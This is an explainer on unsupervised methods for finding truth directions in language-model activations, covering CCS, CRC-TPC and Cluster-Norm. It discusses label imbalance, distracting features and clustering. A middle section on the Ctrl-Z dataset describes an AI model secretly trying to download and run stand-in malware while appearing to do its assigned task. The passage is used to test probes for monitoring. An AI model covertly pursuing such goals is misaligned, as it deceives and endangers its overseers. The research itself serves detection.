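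Pairs can also change sign because the model represents truth more strongly for some questions than for others. In one diagram by Angsten and Hays, only a third of the positive completions are true, and centering flips one pair, so even a probe along the truth direction scores 66.7%. This would happen with truth differences of 2, −1 and −7. Their average is −2, so centering turns them into 4, 1 and −5, which changes the middle pair from negative to positive.

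### A shifted threshold and a weaker direction

The accuracies in the table fall only because centering shifts the scores relative to the threshold. Centering adds the same constant to every pair difference, so it doesn't change their order along a given direction. In the example with q = 0.9, moving the threshold from zero to −0.8t would bring the accuracy back to 98%. A researcher who knows roughly how often "Yes" is right can approximate this correction by moving the threshold until the probe answers "Yes" that often. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the shift doesn't affect it.

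Imbalance also makes the truth direction harder to find, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Suppose a distracting feature contributes +0.7t to half of the pair differences and −0.7t to the other half, independently of truth. Its salience is 0.49t². Truth has a salience of t² when the labels are balanced, so CRC-TPC picks the truth direction, but at q = 0.9 the salience of truth falls to 0.36t² and CRC-TPC picks the distracting feature. Skipping the centering step wouldn't help, because PCA subtracts the mean anyway.

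CCS has the same difficulty. In the previous section's two-coordinate example, where truth is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, the probe with θ = (0, 1) had a loss of 0.072. If "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, the same probe has a loss of 0.184 after centering, hardly better than the 0.20 of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. A probe of the same length that uses a balanced feature with values of 0.7 and −0.7 has a loss of 0.110 whether or not the answers are balanced. As the weights grow, all of these losses except the constant probe's approach zero, so truth remains a possible solution. But the truth probe needs five times as much weight to be as confident about the majority of pairs as before, and gradient descent will probably find the balanced feature first.

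In a LessWrong post about their 2026 paper, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues point out that equal means make it hard for a classifier to learn to answer "no" to most questions. The theorem behind LEACE implies this for convex losses, but it does not always hold for the CCS loss, as the earlier example with one outlying pair shows. At q = 0.99, the centered truth differences have the same pattern, with 0.02t for 99 pairs and −1.98t for the other. Here, however, answering "yes" to 99 questions out of 100 would be correct, so CCS could still separate the pairs perfectly in noiseless data. In real activations, a difference of 0.02t would almost certainly be lost in the noise.

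### Film reviews and textual entailment

To measure the effect on real data, Angsten and Hays took some of the models and datasets from the 2022 paper and removed questions with one of the two answers until they reached the imbalance they wanted. In their post, they plot the results for two datasets. On the IMDB film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both fell as the imbalance grew, and the drop became considerable at a ratio of 20 to 80. On RTE, the textual entailment dataset, the drop was somewhat smaller and became considerable at 10 to 90.

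Mild imbalance did little harm, roughly as the formula for salience predicts. Truth keeps 96% of its salience at a 40 to 60 split and 84% at 30 to 70, but only 64% at 20 to 80 and 36% at 10 to 90. AUROC fell on IMDB, and a shifted threshold alone should barely affect AUROC, so CCS was probably finding worse directions on the unbalanced data.

The difference between the datasets is harder to explain. Perhaps CCS's accuracy on RTE started closer to chance, so it had less to lose. Angsten and Hays were surprised by how well CCS tolerated imbalance on some datasets, but they considered the losses large enough to seriously hamper its use.

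The applications that interest safety researchers are often extremely unbalanced. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether each of many proposed plans would be catastrophic to humanity, where the answer is hopefully "no" almost every time. At q = 0.01, truth would keep 4% of its salience.

### Whether balancing requires labels

Angsten and Hays conclude that CCS is not purely unsupervised, because guaranteeing a balanced dataset requires using ground-truth labels to choose the questions, even though the training algorithm uses no labels.

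This is too strict for some tasks. If every question comes with two candidate answers, such as two possible endings to a story, shuffling their order makes the first answer right about half the time, without anyone needing to know which one is right.

Yes-or-no questions are more difficult. Asking "Is this plan safe?" about a random half of the plans and "Is this plan dangerous?" about the rest brings q close to one half, which keeps centering from removing the truth signal. But the rewording also creates a distracting feature, whether the text calls the plan safe. If 99% of the plans are safe, a probe that detects only this feature would be right on 99% of the training data and would miss every dangerous plan.

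### Math solutions

Canavan and colleagues tested imbalance on newer models. They subtracted each group's mean without scaling, as in the formula above. They measured AUROC, so their results reflect the direction a probe finds and not its threshold.

Their first dataset consists of language models' solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. Each contrast pair shows one solution twice, once labeled true and once labeled false. The researchers varied the share of correct solutions in the training set, which is q for this prompt, from 0% to 100%. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, at the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified dataset, and tested whether the probes ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

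When all training solutions were correct, CCS and CRC-TPC did much worse than with balanced training data, as the argument about centering predicts. When all were incorrect, both methods did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising, since centering should remove the truth signal in both cases.

The formula 4q(1 − q)t² can't explain the asymmetry either, because it gives zero at both ends. It assumes, however, that truth contributes exactly t or −t to every pair. If t and −t are only the averages for correct and incorrect solutions, the variance along the truth direction becomes

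4q(1 − q)t² + q·v₁ + (1 − q)·v₀

where v₁ is the variance among correct solutions and v₀ the variance among incorrect ones. With only incorrect solutions, v₀ remains, and with only correct solutions, v₁ remains. Wrong solutions may well differ more from one another, since some contain an obvious blunder and others a single slip near the end. A probe trained only on wrong solutions could then learn to rank them by how wrong they look to the model, and the same direction would place correct solutions at the far end. This would fit the results, but Canavan and colleagues did not test it. One could check by projecting both kinds of solution onto the direction of a probe trained with labels and comparing v₀ with v₁.

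### Shell commands

The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, is closer to a practical use. It contains sequences of ten bash commands, which are text instructions to a computer's operating system. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the commands, either while honestly doing an assigned task or while secretly trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The full dataset has 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks. About two thirds of the sequences are safe, and no task appears in both the training and test sets. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, using the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

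With 99% or 100% safe examples, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe trained with labels on an easy, unrelated task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and then applied to the commands. It reached 0.87 on the larger model. The balance of the commands can't affect this probe's direction, because it isn't trained on them. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data.

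The Ctrl-Z results are weaker evidence about imbalance than they appear. According to Canavan and colleagues, the unsupervised methods already did badly on the balanced version because of distracting features such as answer length, and unbalanced data often made them worse. Because accuracy was already so low, it is difficult to tell how much the imbalance contributed. A probe could also gain some accuracy on this dataset by recognizing commands from a weaker model, which had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones.

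Together, the GSM8K and Ctrl-Z results show that label balance alone predicts accuracy poorly. On GSM8K, accuracy depended heavily on whether true or false answers were more common, which a researcher without labels would not know.

### Rebalancing with rough labels

Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, to give the training examples rough labels, then sampling equal numbers from each predicted class. They did not test this, and they warn that distracting features and unanswerable questions could mislead the weak classifier too.

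Even without such complications, the gain would be limited. Suppose that "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions and the weak classifier is right 80% of the time for either answer. The correct answer is then "Yes" for 97% of the questions it labels "Yes", but also for 69% of those it labels "No", because its mistakes outnumber the questions it correctly labels "No". Sampling equally from both groups gives q = 0.83, which raises the salience of truth from 36% to 56% of its balanced value. Starting from q = 0.99, the same procedure gives q = 0.98 and raises the salience only from 4% to 8%. Rough labels therefore help little when the imbalance is severe. If a researcher divides the dataset into clusters and centers each one separately, the correct answers also have to be balanced within every cluster.

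## Why distracting features survive whole-dataset normalization

Even when each answer is right half the time, a probe can learn the wrong feature. In the random-word experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, many probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". This is puzzling because both completions in a pair contain the same word, which should add the same amount to both activations and cancel in the pair difference.

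A probe that detected only "Banana" would also have a high CCS loss. If it gave every "Banana" text a probability of 0.9 and every "Shed" text 0.1, the two probabilities in a pair would sum to 1.8 or 0.2, and the consistency term would be 0.64 either way. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a total loss of only 0.20. The probes must therefore have used something that depends on the word but differs between the two completions.

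### How the word gets into the pair difference

Laurito and colleagues suggest that models represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. Their main example is the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose the conditions are "the answer is 'positive'" and "the word is 'Banana'". A text with "positive" and "Banana" meets both, so the XOR is false. Its partner, with "negative" and "Banana", meets only one, so the XOR is true. The XOR therefore differs between the two texts even though both contain "Banana".

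In slightly simplified notation, their pair difference has four terms:

φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻) = a + cⱼ + s·t + s·uⱼ

Here j is 1 for "Banana" and 2 for "Shed", and s is 1 if the positive completion is true and −1 if the negative one is. The word's own direction does not appear, because it has canceled. Assume that each word occurs in half the pairs and that both answers are right equally often for each word. Centering then subtracts the averages in the third column:

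| Term | Where the difference comes from | Average | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The appended answer | a | 0 |
| cⱼ | The answer combined with the word | ½(c₁ + c₂) | ±½(c₁ − c₂) |
| s·t | Truth | 0 | s·t |
| s·uⱼ | Truth combined with the word | 0 | s·uⱼ |

The centered pair difference is therefore

φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) = s·t + s·uⱼ ± ½(c₁ − c₂)

with a plus for "Banana" and a minus for "Shed". The last term depends only on the word, and a probe that uses it will sort the pairs by word. If the combination is an exact XOR, c₁ and c₂ are equal and opposite. Their average is then zero, so centering removes nothing from this term.

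We can add this to the earlier example, in which the answer contributed 2 or −2 to an activation and truth contributed 1 or −1. Let the word contribute 3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed". Let a fourth coordinate be 1.5 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1.5 for the other two combinations. In the order answer, word, combination, truth, the pair differences are:

| Word | Right answer | Raw difference | After centering |
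|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | (4, 0, 3, 2) | (0, 0, 3, 2) |
| Banana | negative | (4, 0, 3, −2) | (0, 0, 3, −2) |
| Shed | positive | (4, 0, −3, 2) | (0, 0, −3, 2) |
| Shed | negative | (4, 0, −3, −2) | (0, 0, −3, −2) |

The combination now has a variance of 9 and truth has a variance of 4, so CRC-TPC selects the combination. A probe along the combination identifies the word every time but the right answer half the time. At equal weights, the CCS loss is also lower for this probe (0.033) than for one along truth (0.072).

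A distracting feature can survive normalization without being an exact XOR. If appending "positive" instead of "negative" shifts the activation by 4 in "Banana" texts and by 3 in "Shed" texts, centering subtracts 3.5 from both and leaves 0.5 and −0.5. A remainder like this is left whenever the answer's effect depends systematically on the word.

The results for CRC-TPC and k-means, a standard clustering method, show that the pair differences still contain information about the distracting word after normalization. Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods only these differences, and both separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. As an earlier section showed, using separate scales for the two groups could also preserve this information. But Farquhar and colleagues describe dividing by the average standard deviation in each dimension, which suggests a shared scale.

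### Evidence that models represent XORs

The best-known evidence for XOR directions comes from Sam Marks, who expected to find none. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), he took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained logistic regressions on Llama-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. They predicted almost perfectly whether a statement met exactly one of two conditions, beginning with "Alice" or containing "not", although the model has no obvious use for this combination.

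Marks also centered the negated and unnegated statements separately, just as whole-dataset normalization separately centers the statements with each appended answer. This centering prevented a linear probe from detecting "not", but a probe could still detect the XOR of "not" and "Alice".

Probes can get part of this accuracy even if the model doesn't represent the XOR linearly. If a model represents two features linearly, a linear probe can detect whether at least one is present. That agrees with the XOR except when both are present, so it is right in 75% of cases. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed 75%. Higher accuracy therefore seems to depend on something the model learned in training.

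Two commenters on Marks's post got weaker results. One tried the test on a different model with 100,000 Amazon reviews, combining "Alice" with the review's sentiment. Probes for the separate features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, no better than the baseline. The other found that XOR probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

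Commenters also questioned the data split, because some probes on the shuffled network scored below 50%. Marks agreed that his training and test sets were not independent. He had split a small, balanced set of statements, so if statements about India were mostly true in the training set, they were mostly false in the test set. This lowers test accuracy, so it can't explain the near-perfect XOR scores. He reran the experiment on 10,000 texts as a sanity check but thought a thorough test would need features that aren't tied to single words.

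It is also unclear why the XORs are there. A model may compute many combinations because some will be useful later. One commenter proposed instead that a model may represent each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, because the two compete for the same attention heads. The explanation hardly matters for normalization, since c₁ differs from c₂ either way, and a probe's behavior depends on how large the difference is.

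Marks found that the XOR direction had low variance. Negation lay along the first principal component of the activations and the name along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. This is compatible with the random-word experiment, where the word dominated the pair differences, because contrast pairs remove much of the variance from other features. In the numerical example, the word has the largest variance in the raw activations (9), followed by the answer (4), the combination (2.25) and truth (1). Subtraction cancels the word and centering removes the answer, so the combination has the largest remaining variance.

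Truth is also a combination of this kind. A completed film-review prompt is true if the appended answer matches the review's sentiment, so its truth depends on the answer and the sentiment together, just as the distracting feature depends on the answer and the word. A commenter on Marks's post made the same point about contrast pairs in general. A normalization that removed every combination involving the answer would therefore also remove truth.

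There is good evidence that models represent meaningful combinations of features. Schouten and Bloem used statements pairing a city with the correct or an incorrect country, each with and without a negation. In Llama-2-7b they found three perpendicular directions. One separated true from false statements, one tracked whether the statement would be true without its negation, and one tracked the negation itself. The truth of the full statement is the XOR of the other two features. Understanding the sentence requires this combination, unlike the combination of "Alice" and "not".

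### Salience and the CCS loss

CRC-TPC picks the direction of highest variance by definition. For CCS the connection is less direct. Let X and Y be the projections of a pair's normalized activations onto some direction w, so X = w·φ̃(x⁺) and Y = w·φ̃(x⁻). The variance of the pair difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY) − (E[X] − E[Y])²

Centering makes E[X] and E[Y] zero, which leaves EleutherAI's formula for CRC-TPC, here for a single direction:

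Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

Laurito and colleagues compare the two squares to the confidence term of the CCS loss and −2E(XY) to the consistency term. For the word direction in the example, X and Y are both 3 or both −3, so the sum is 9 + 9 − 18 = 0. For the combination, the sum is 2.25 + 2.25 + 4.5 = 9. Laurito and colleagues conclude that CCS favors features along which the pair differences vary a lot.

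For a probe with small weights, we can derive the preference from the original loss itself. Let X and Y now be the probe's scores before the sigmoid, and set the offset b to zero. Near zero, σ(z) is about ½ + z/4. The smaller of the two probabilities is then about ½ + min(X, Y)/4, and its square is about ¼ + min(X, Y)/4. Since min(X, Y) = ½(X + Y) − ½|X − Y| and the scores average zero, the mean loss is approximately

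¼ − ⅛·E|X − Y|

The consistency term is negligible while the scores are small, because it depends on their squares. The loss therefore falls fastest along directions where the pair differences have the largest average size, rather than the largest variance.

This doesn't prove that a fully trained probe points along the most salient direction. Suppose one feature gives every pair scores of 0.5 and −0.5, with the sign varying between pairs. The pair differences are 1 or −1 and have a variance of 1. A second feature gives half the pairs scores of 2 and −2, also with varying sign, and gives both members of every other pair a score of 0. Its pair differences have a variance of 8. At these weights, the second feature has a loss of 0.132, slightly lower than the first feature's 0.143. With weights ten times larger, the first feature's loss is almost zero, while the second's can't go below 0.10,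 because a pair with two identical scores always has a loss of at least 0.20. The more salient feature therefore has the lower loss at the start but the higher loss if training continues long enough.

Whether a CCS probe favors high-variance directions can depend on which loss term it is trained on. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with one of the two terms removed, on five datasets where ordinary CCS works well. The confidence term was meant only to prevent the constant 0.5 solution, yet probes trained on it alone had an average accuracy between 81% and 100%, compared with 60% to 70% for probes trained on consistency alone. On IMDB, the confidence-only probes pointed toward the first principal component of the activations, with an average cosine similarity above 0.5 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). The consistency-only probes had almost no component along the top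 few principal directions.

CCS, though, does not always learn the direction with the most variance in the pair differences. On the city statements where CRC-TPC scored 51% at the full stop, all 30 CCS probes scored 98% or 99%. Salience influences which feature CCS learns but does not fully determine it, unlike in CRC-TPC.

### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about the CCS loss. The first, covered in an earlier section, is that for any yes/no property h of the questions, a probe that outputs h for the positive completion and 1 − h for the negative one has zero loss. If h is 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed", this probe outputs 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and 0 otherwise. It therefore detects the combination in the numerical example. If the activations contain a direction for that combination, a linear probe can get arbitrarily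 close to this solution.

The second theorem covers imperfect probes, such as those that training produces. For any probe p and any way g of sorting the questions into two groups, there is a new probe that classifies every question as g does and has the same loss as p. The new probe keeps p's two probabilities for each question that p already classifies as g does, and replaces each probability with one minus itself for the rest.

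Suppose the replacement turns a pair's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is still 0.1 away from one, so the consistency term stays at 0.01. The symmetric confidence term squares the smallest of the two probabilities and their complements, which is 0.1 in both cases, so it also stays at 0.01. The averaged prediction p̃ changes from 0.85 to 0.15, so the question moves to the other group. The proof needs the symmetric loss because the original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01.

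The second theorem means that a probe's loss, however low, is no evidence about which feature the probe has learned. It has the same limit as the first theorem, because flipping the answers to an arbitrary set of questions will usually require a probe much more complicated than a linear one.

### Random words

To test what probes learn in practice, Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla at layer 30 of 80, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They ran every method with 50 seeds and reported all the results. They used untrained random probes as a lower baseline and logistic regression with labels as an upper baseline.

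On IMDB with Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well under the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy fell to 50% when "Banana" or "Shed" followed the appended answer.

The effect depends on how salient truth is to begin with. On DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, Chinchilla's top principal component separated right answers from wrong ones, and the second separated the extra words. CRC-TPC and k-means therefore still found the right answers, while CCS found either the answers or the words, depending on the seed. With T5-11B on the same dataset, all the unsupervised methods were near chance. Logistic regression could solve the task, so the activations contained the answer, but probably not prominently enough for the unsupervised methods to find it. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the extra word, although some CCS probes still learned it.

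### Explicit and implicit opinions

Real datasets rarely contain anything as blatant as a stray "Banana", so the next experiment used Alice's opinion of the review. The prompt introduced her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, stated her view, and ended with "I think it is" and the appended answer. The unsupervised methods predicted her view at every layer of Chinchilla that Farquhar and colleagues tried. The researchers also varied how often the prompt repeated her view, from zero to seven times. One mention was enough for the methods to predict it in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, perhaps because of its instruction tuning.

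These probes may have detected whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match, rather than an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that the results are equally compatible with either explanation. For example, "Alice thinks it is positive" matches the completion "I think it is positive" but not "I think it is negative." As in the random-word experiment, such a feature would combine the appended answer with another word, and it would not require the model to represent what Alice believes.

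The implicit-opinion experiment avoids this problem by never giving Alice's view on the question being tested. The prompt contains three worked examples of Alice choosing between two topics for a DBpedia text. She gets all three right in the default version. In the modified version, she gets the two about companies wrong, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company". Every question has the same introduction, and half of the final texts are about companies. Farquhar and colleagues fixed each probe's sign using only the other topics, to see whether its answers reversed on companies.

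With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes did reverse, giving Alice's answer on companies and the correct answer elsewhere. This reversal corresponds to the term s·uⱼ in the formula for the pair difference, with the topic in place of the word. The term has the same sign as truth for one group of questions and the opposite sign for the other. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly gave the correct answer, although the plotted pair differences formed four clusters, which a method could have divided by either the correct answer or Alice's.

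The evidence here is weaker than in the other experiments. T5-FLAN-XXL remained accurate with both prompts. T5-11B scored about 60% on the other topics even with the default prompt, apparently because its probes had mostly learned to recognize companies. Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce the result on three models and got high accuracies with the standard normalization. The prompt is also ambiguous about what counts as true, because it ends in "Alice says" and a choice. The completion with her wrong answer better describes what she would say, so a probe that selects it could be tracking whether the sentence about Alice is true.

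### Wording, and agreement between methods

In the TruthfulQA experiment, which adds no distracting feature, instructions to interpret questions literally improved accuracy on Chinchilla. The instructions came from a prompt that earlier researchers had written for this dataset, which gives them to a Professor Smith. Farquhar and colleagues tried the instructions with and without the professor. Both versions improved accuracy, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means, so the professor was not responsible for the improvement. On T5-11B most results were at chance, and on T5-FLAN-XXL the differences were less systematic.

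The instructions are identical in every text, so centering and subtraction each remove any constant shift they cause. The instructions must therefore have changed how the model processed the questions that followed, which changed the size of the features in the pair differences. Normalization can't undo this kind of change, because the change happens before the researcher reads out the activations.

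The agreement between CCS and CRC-TPC mentioned earlier is high compared with what we would expect if the two methods were right independently of each other. Two such methods with accuracies of 90% and 80% would agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the questions. The actual agreement was higher than this kind of estimate for every model and dataset tested. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the value of the consistency condition and infer that future unsupervised methods may behave similarly even if they are motivated differently.

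Agreement between the methods is weak evidence for either conclusion, because both use the same activations and some questions are harder for the model than others. Two probes with different directions would tend to fail on the same hard questions, and so agree more often than if their errors were independent. Comparing the directions would be a more specific test. CRC-TPC and k-means matched or beat CCS across Chinchilla's layers on the default prompts without using the CCS loss, which is stronger evidence against the consistency condition.

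### Will better consistency conditions help?

The loss could include more consistency requirements than the one relating a statement to its negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect that this would rule out trivial features like "Banana", but they doubt that it would identify a model's own knowledge. A powerful model can probably simulate other beliefs that are as logically consistent as its own, and a probe that checks only for consistency could not tell them apart.

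Burns argued that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so one could list them all and work out which is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that there are likely to be many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Their experiments with Alice are their closest test of this hypothesis, but given the alternative explanations, those experiments don't establish that a probe has found anyone's beliefs.

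Schouten and Bloem see an advantage in the same findings, because if CCS can find features other than truth, it is useful for more than eliciting knowledge. For example, a researcher interested in negation can build pairs that differ in negation and look for the direction that separates them. Schouten and Bloem's own method returns a set of directions, ranked by how strongly the members of a pair contrast along each, so the researcher can see a second or third feature in the data instead of unknowingly getting it in place of the first.

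Farquhar and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they also say contrast pairs may remain a useful tool for interpreting models. But the reply changes the goal. Someone still has to decide which of the several directions represents truth, and Schouten and Bloem did so by reading examples and checking accuracy against known answers. That check isn't available for questions nobody can answer, so the distracting feature has to be removed from the data before the search begins.

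## How Cluster-Norm works and when it should fail

Cluster-Norm can remove a distracting feature that nobody has identified in advance. Laurito and colleagues sort the contrast pairs into clusters with similar activations, then center and scale each cluster separately. If the "Banana" pairs form one cluster and the "Shed" pairs another, all pairs in a cluster share the same word, so subtracting the cluster's means removes the effects of both the word and the appended answer.

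### The algorithm

1. Run both completions of every pair through the language model and keep the residual stream at the final token of one layer.
2. Average the two activations of each pair: ½[φ(x⁺) + φ(x⁻)].
3. Divide these pair averages into clusters with an algorithm called HDBSCAN.
4. Within each cluster, normalize the positive completions with their own mean and standard deviation, and the negative completions with theirs.
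5. Put all the pairs back together and train a single CCS or CRC-TPC probe on them.

Step 4 applies the whole-dataset normalization formula to each cluster separately, using that cluster's own statistics. With only one cluster, the two normalizations are identical. The clusters affect only training, because Laurito and colleagues normalize the test data as a whole.

Cluster-Norm changes only the probe's input, so it can be applied before any method that works on contrast pairs. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library for comparing such methods. The library offers CCS, supervised probes and an extension of CRC-TPC, but the description doesn't list Cluster-Norm, so a user would probably have to add the clustering step.

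HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) looks for dense groups of points separated by sparser regions. For a given distance ε, it links points that lie within ε of each other and leaves out points with too few neighbors. A large ε links everything into one group, which breaks up as ε shrinks. HDBSCAN goes through the possible values of ε and keeps the groups that are most stable as ε changes.

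Laurito and colleagues used scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.HDBSCAN* with its default Euclidean distance and minimum cluster size of five pairs. In their view, HDBSCAN has an advantage over k-means because it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It also has no random starting point, so rerunning it on the same activations gives the same clusters, and any remaining variation across seeds must come from training the probe. But because the clustering comes before any scaling, coordinates with a large spread account for most of the distance between two pairs, whether or not they have anything to do with the distracting feature.

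### Three features and two clusters

Clustering the individual activations would be risky. If HDBSCAN put true texts in one cluster and false texts in another, truth would be constant within each cluster and centering would remove it. Averaging each pair cancels truth, because one completion is true and the other false, and it also cancels the answer-token direction. The average keeps what the two completions share, including the word "Banana" or "Shed".

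We can follow this through with the example from the previous section, making truth half as strong, so that it contributes 1 or −1 to the pair difference. The other contributions stay the same. In the order answer, combination, truth, the pair differences are:

| Word | Right answer | Raw | Centered over the whole dataset | Centered within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | (4, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
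| Banana | negative | (4, 3, −1) | (0, 3, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Shed | positive | (4, −3, 1) | (0, −3, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Shed | negative | (4, −3, −1) | (0, −3, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

Whole-dataset centering subtracts (4, 0, 0) from every row. The combination then has a variance of 9 and truth a variance of 1, so CRC-TPC sorts the pairs by word. Cluster-Norm first clusters the pair averages. These differ only in the word's own coordinate, which is 3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed", so HDBSCAN finds one cluster for each word. The clusters' mean differences are (4, 3, 0) and (4, −3, 0), and subtracting each from the rows in its own cluster leaves only truth.

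CCS benefits in the same way. At equal weights, its loss after whole-dataset centering is 0.033 for a probe along the combination and 0.143 for one along truth. Centering within clusters makes the combination zero everywhere, so a probe that relies on it can't reach a loss below 0.20.

This works even if the combination is not an exact XOR, because centering removes any effect that is the same for all pairs in a cluster.

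### Mixed clusters and unclustered pairs

If the distracting feature is strong, the clusters must contain almost no misplaced pairs. Suppose a share e of the pairs in each cluster contains the other cluster's word. The variance of the combination within a cluster is 9 · 4e(1 − e). With 5% of the pairs misplaced, this is 1.71, which is still more than the variance of truth, so CRC-TPC still selects the word feature. Truth has the higher variance only if fewer than about 3% of the pairs are in the wrong cluster.

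Random words probably make clean clusters easy to find. In the prompts that Laurito and colleagues used, the random word comes last, after the appended answer. The activations come from the final token, which is the word itself or its last piece, so the word's effect on them is likely to be large. Other distracting features may have little effect on the pair average but a large effect on the pair difference. HDBSCAN clusters only the averages, so it could miss such a feature.

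HDBSCAN can also leave pairs unclustered, and scikit-learn labels these as noise (−1). The paper by Laurito and colleagues does not specify how to normalize them, and the choice can matter.

A program that loops over the distinct labels would treat the unclustered pairs as one more cluster, although they may have nothing in common. If half of them contain "Banana" and half "Shed", centering them together leaves the combination at 3 and −3. Its variance over the whole dataset is then 9 times the share of unclustered pairs, so it exceeds the variance of truth once that share passes one ninth. Dropping the unclustered pairs avoids this but shrinks the training set and may remove the more unusual questions. Assigning each one to the nearest cluster keeps all the data but may misplace more pairs.

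How a program treats unclustered pairs also matters when there is no distracting feature to remove. By default, scikit-learn's HDBSCAN never returns exactly one cluster, so on a dataset without clear groups it either divides the pairs anyway or labels them all as noise. If the program treats noise as a cluster, labeling every pair as noise gives the same result as whole-dataset normalization.

This might explain Laurito and colleagues' plot of the top three principal components of the pair differences for CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. They saw no difference between the two normalizations. However, clusters with nearly equal mean differences would give the same result, so one would have to check the cluster sizes to tell which explanation is right.

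### What centering within clusters costs

For any feature, the variance of the pair differences is the average variance within clusters plus the variance of the cluster means. Centering over the whole dataset preserves both, while centering within each cluster removes the variance of the means. This removes the distracting word's feature, because all its variance is between clusters. Truth also loses variance if the right answer is "Yes" more often in some clusters than in others.

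Let qⱼ be the share of pairs in cluster j whose positive completion is true, and wⱼ the cluster's share of all pairs. If truth contributes t or −t to the pair difference, its variance within the cluster is 4qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)t², the same formula as for a whole dataset with label balance qⱼ. Averaging over clusters gives the salience of truth after Cluster-Norm:

t² · Σⱼ wⱼ · 4qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)

Compared with whole-dataset centering, the loss is

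4t² · Σⱼ wⱼ(qⱼ − q)²

where q is the label balance of the whole dataset. This is zero if all clusters have the same label balance and positive otherwise. Centering within clusters therefore never makes truth more salient in absolute terms. It helps only by reducing other features more than it reduces truth.

Truth can lose much of its salience even if the dataset as a whole is balanced. Suppose two clusters of equal size have q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.1. "Yes" is right half the time overall, so truth keeps its full salience of t² after whole-dataset centering. Centering within each cluster reduces this to 4 · 0.9 · 0.1 · t² = 0.36t².

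This could easily happen with a distracting feature that is correlated with truth. In the explicit-opinion experiment, the prompts assigned Alice a random opinion of each film review. If she were right 90% of the time and the clusters followed her opinion, the reviews she called positive would have q₁ = 0.9 and those she called negative would have q₂ = 0.1. Cluster-Norm would remove her opinion, but also 64% of the salience of truth. Another distracting feature, with a variance of 0.5 before and after normalization, would then have a higher variance than truth.

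In that situation, measured accuracy could fall even if Cluster-Norm worked as intended. A probe that predicted Alice's opinion would score 90%, and a probe trained after Cluster-Norm might well score lower. One would have to test the probe on reviews where Alice was wrong to judge the normalization.

The formula covers only centering, but Cluster-Norm also divides by the cluster's standard deviation. This scaling probably restores little of the truth variance that centering removed, because truth is likely only a small part of the variation on any coordinate. Scaling also enlarges the noise on the coordinate by the same factor. If truth were the only source of variation on a coordinate, scaling would bring its variance back up, except in clusters where every pair has the same right answer.

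### The pair average can contain the answer

Laurito and colleagues describe the clustering as "effectively blind" to truth because it uses pair averages. They list as a limitation that their method relies on these averages containing no information related to knowledge. They write that this seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation.

The average of a pair's two activations can show the answer to the question, although it cannot show which completion is true. Both completions of a film-review pair contain the same review, so the model probably represents the review's sentiment in both activations, and averaging would preserve it. This sentiment is information related to knowledge in the relevant sense because it determines which completion is true.

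If HDBSCAN split the pairs by sentiment, Cluster-Norm would remove the truth signal completely. Every completion ending in "positive" would be true in a cluster of favorable reviews (qⱼ = 1) and false in a cluster of unfavorable ones (qⱼ = 0), so neither cluster would contribute to the sum in the formula. Laurito and colleagues state the assumption but do not discuss this consequence, which is an inference from the formula.

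The same could happen with factual claims. The CommonClaim prompts present a claim, ask whether it is true or false, and append "True" or "False". The claim's truth does not depend on the appended word, so the model may represent it in both completions. This is plausible because one of the directions that Schouten and Bloem found in Llama-2-7b tracked whether a statement would be true without its negation, which is information that the negated and unnegated versions share.

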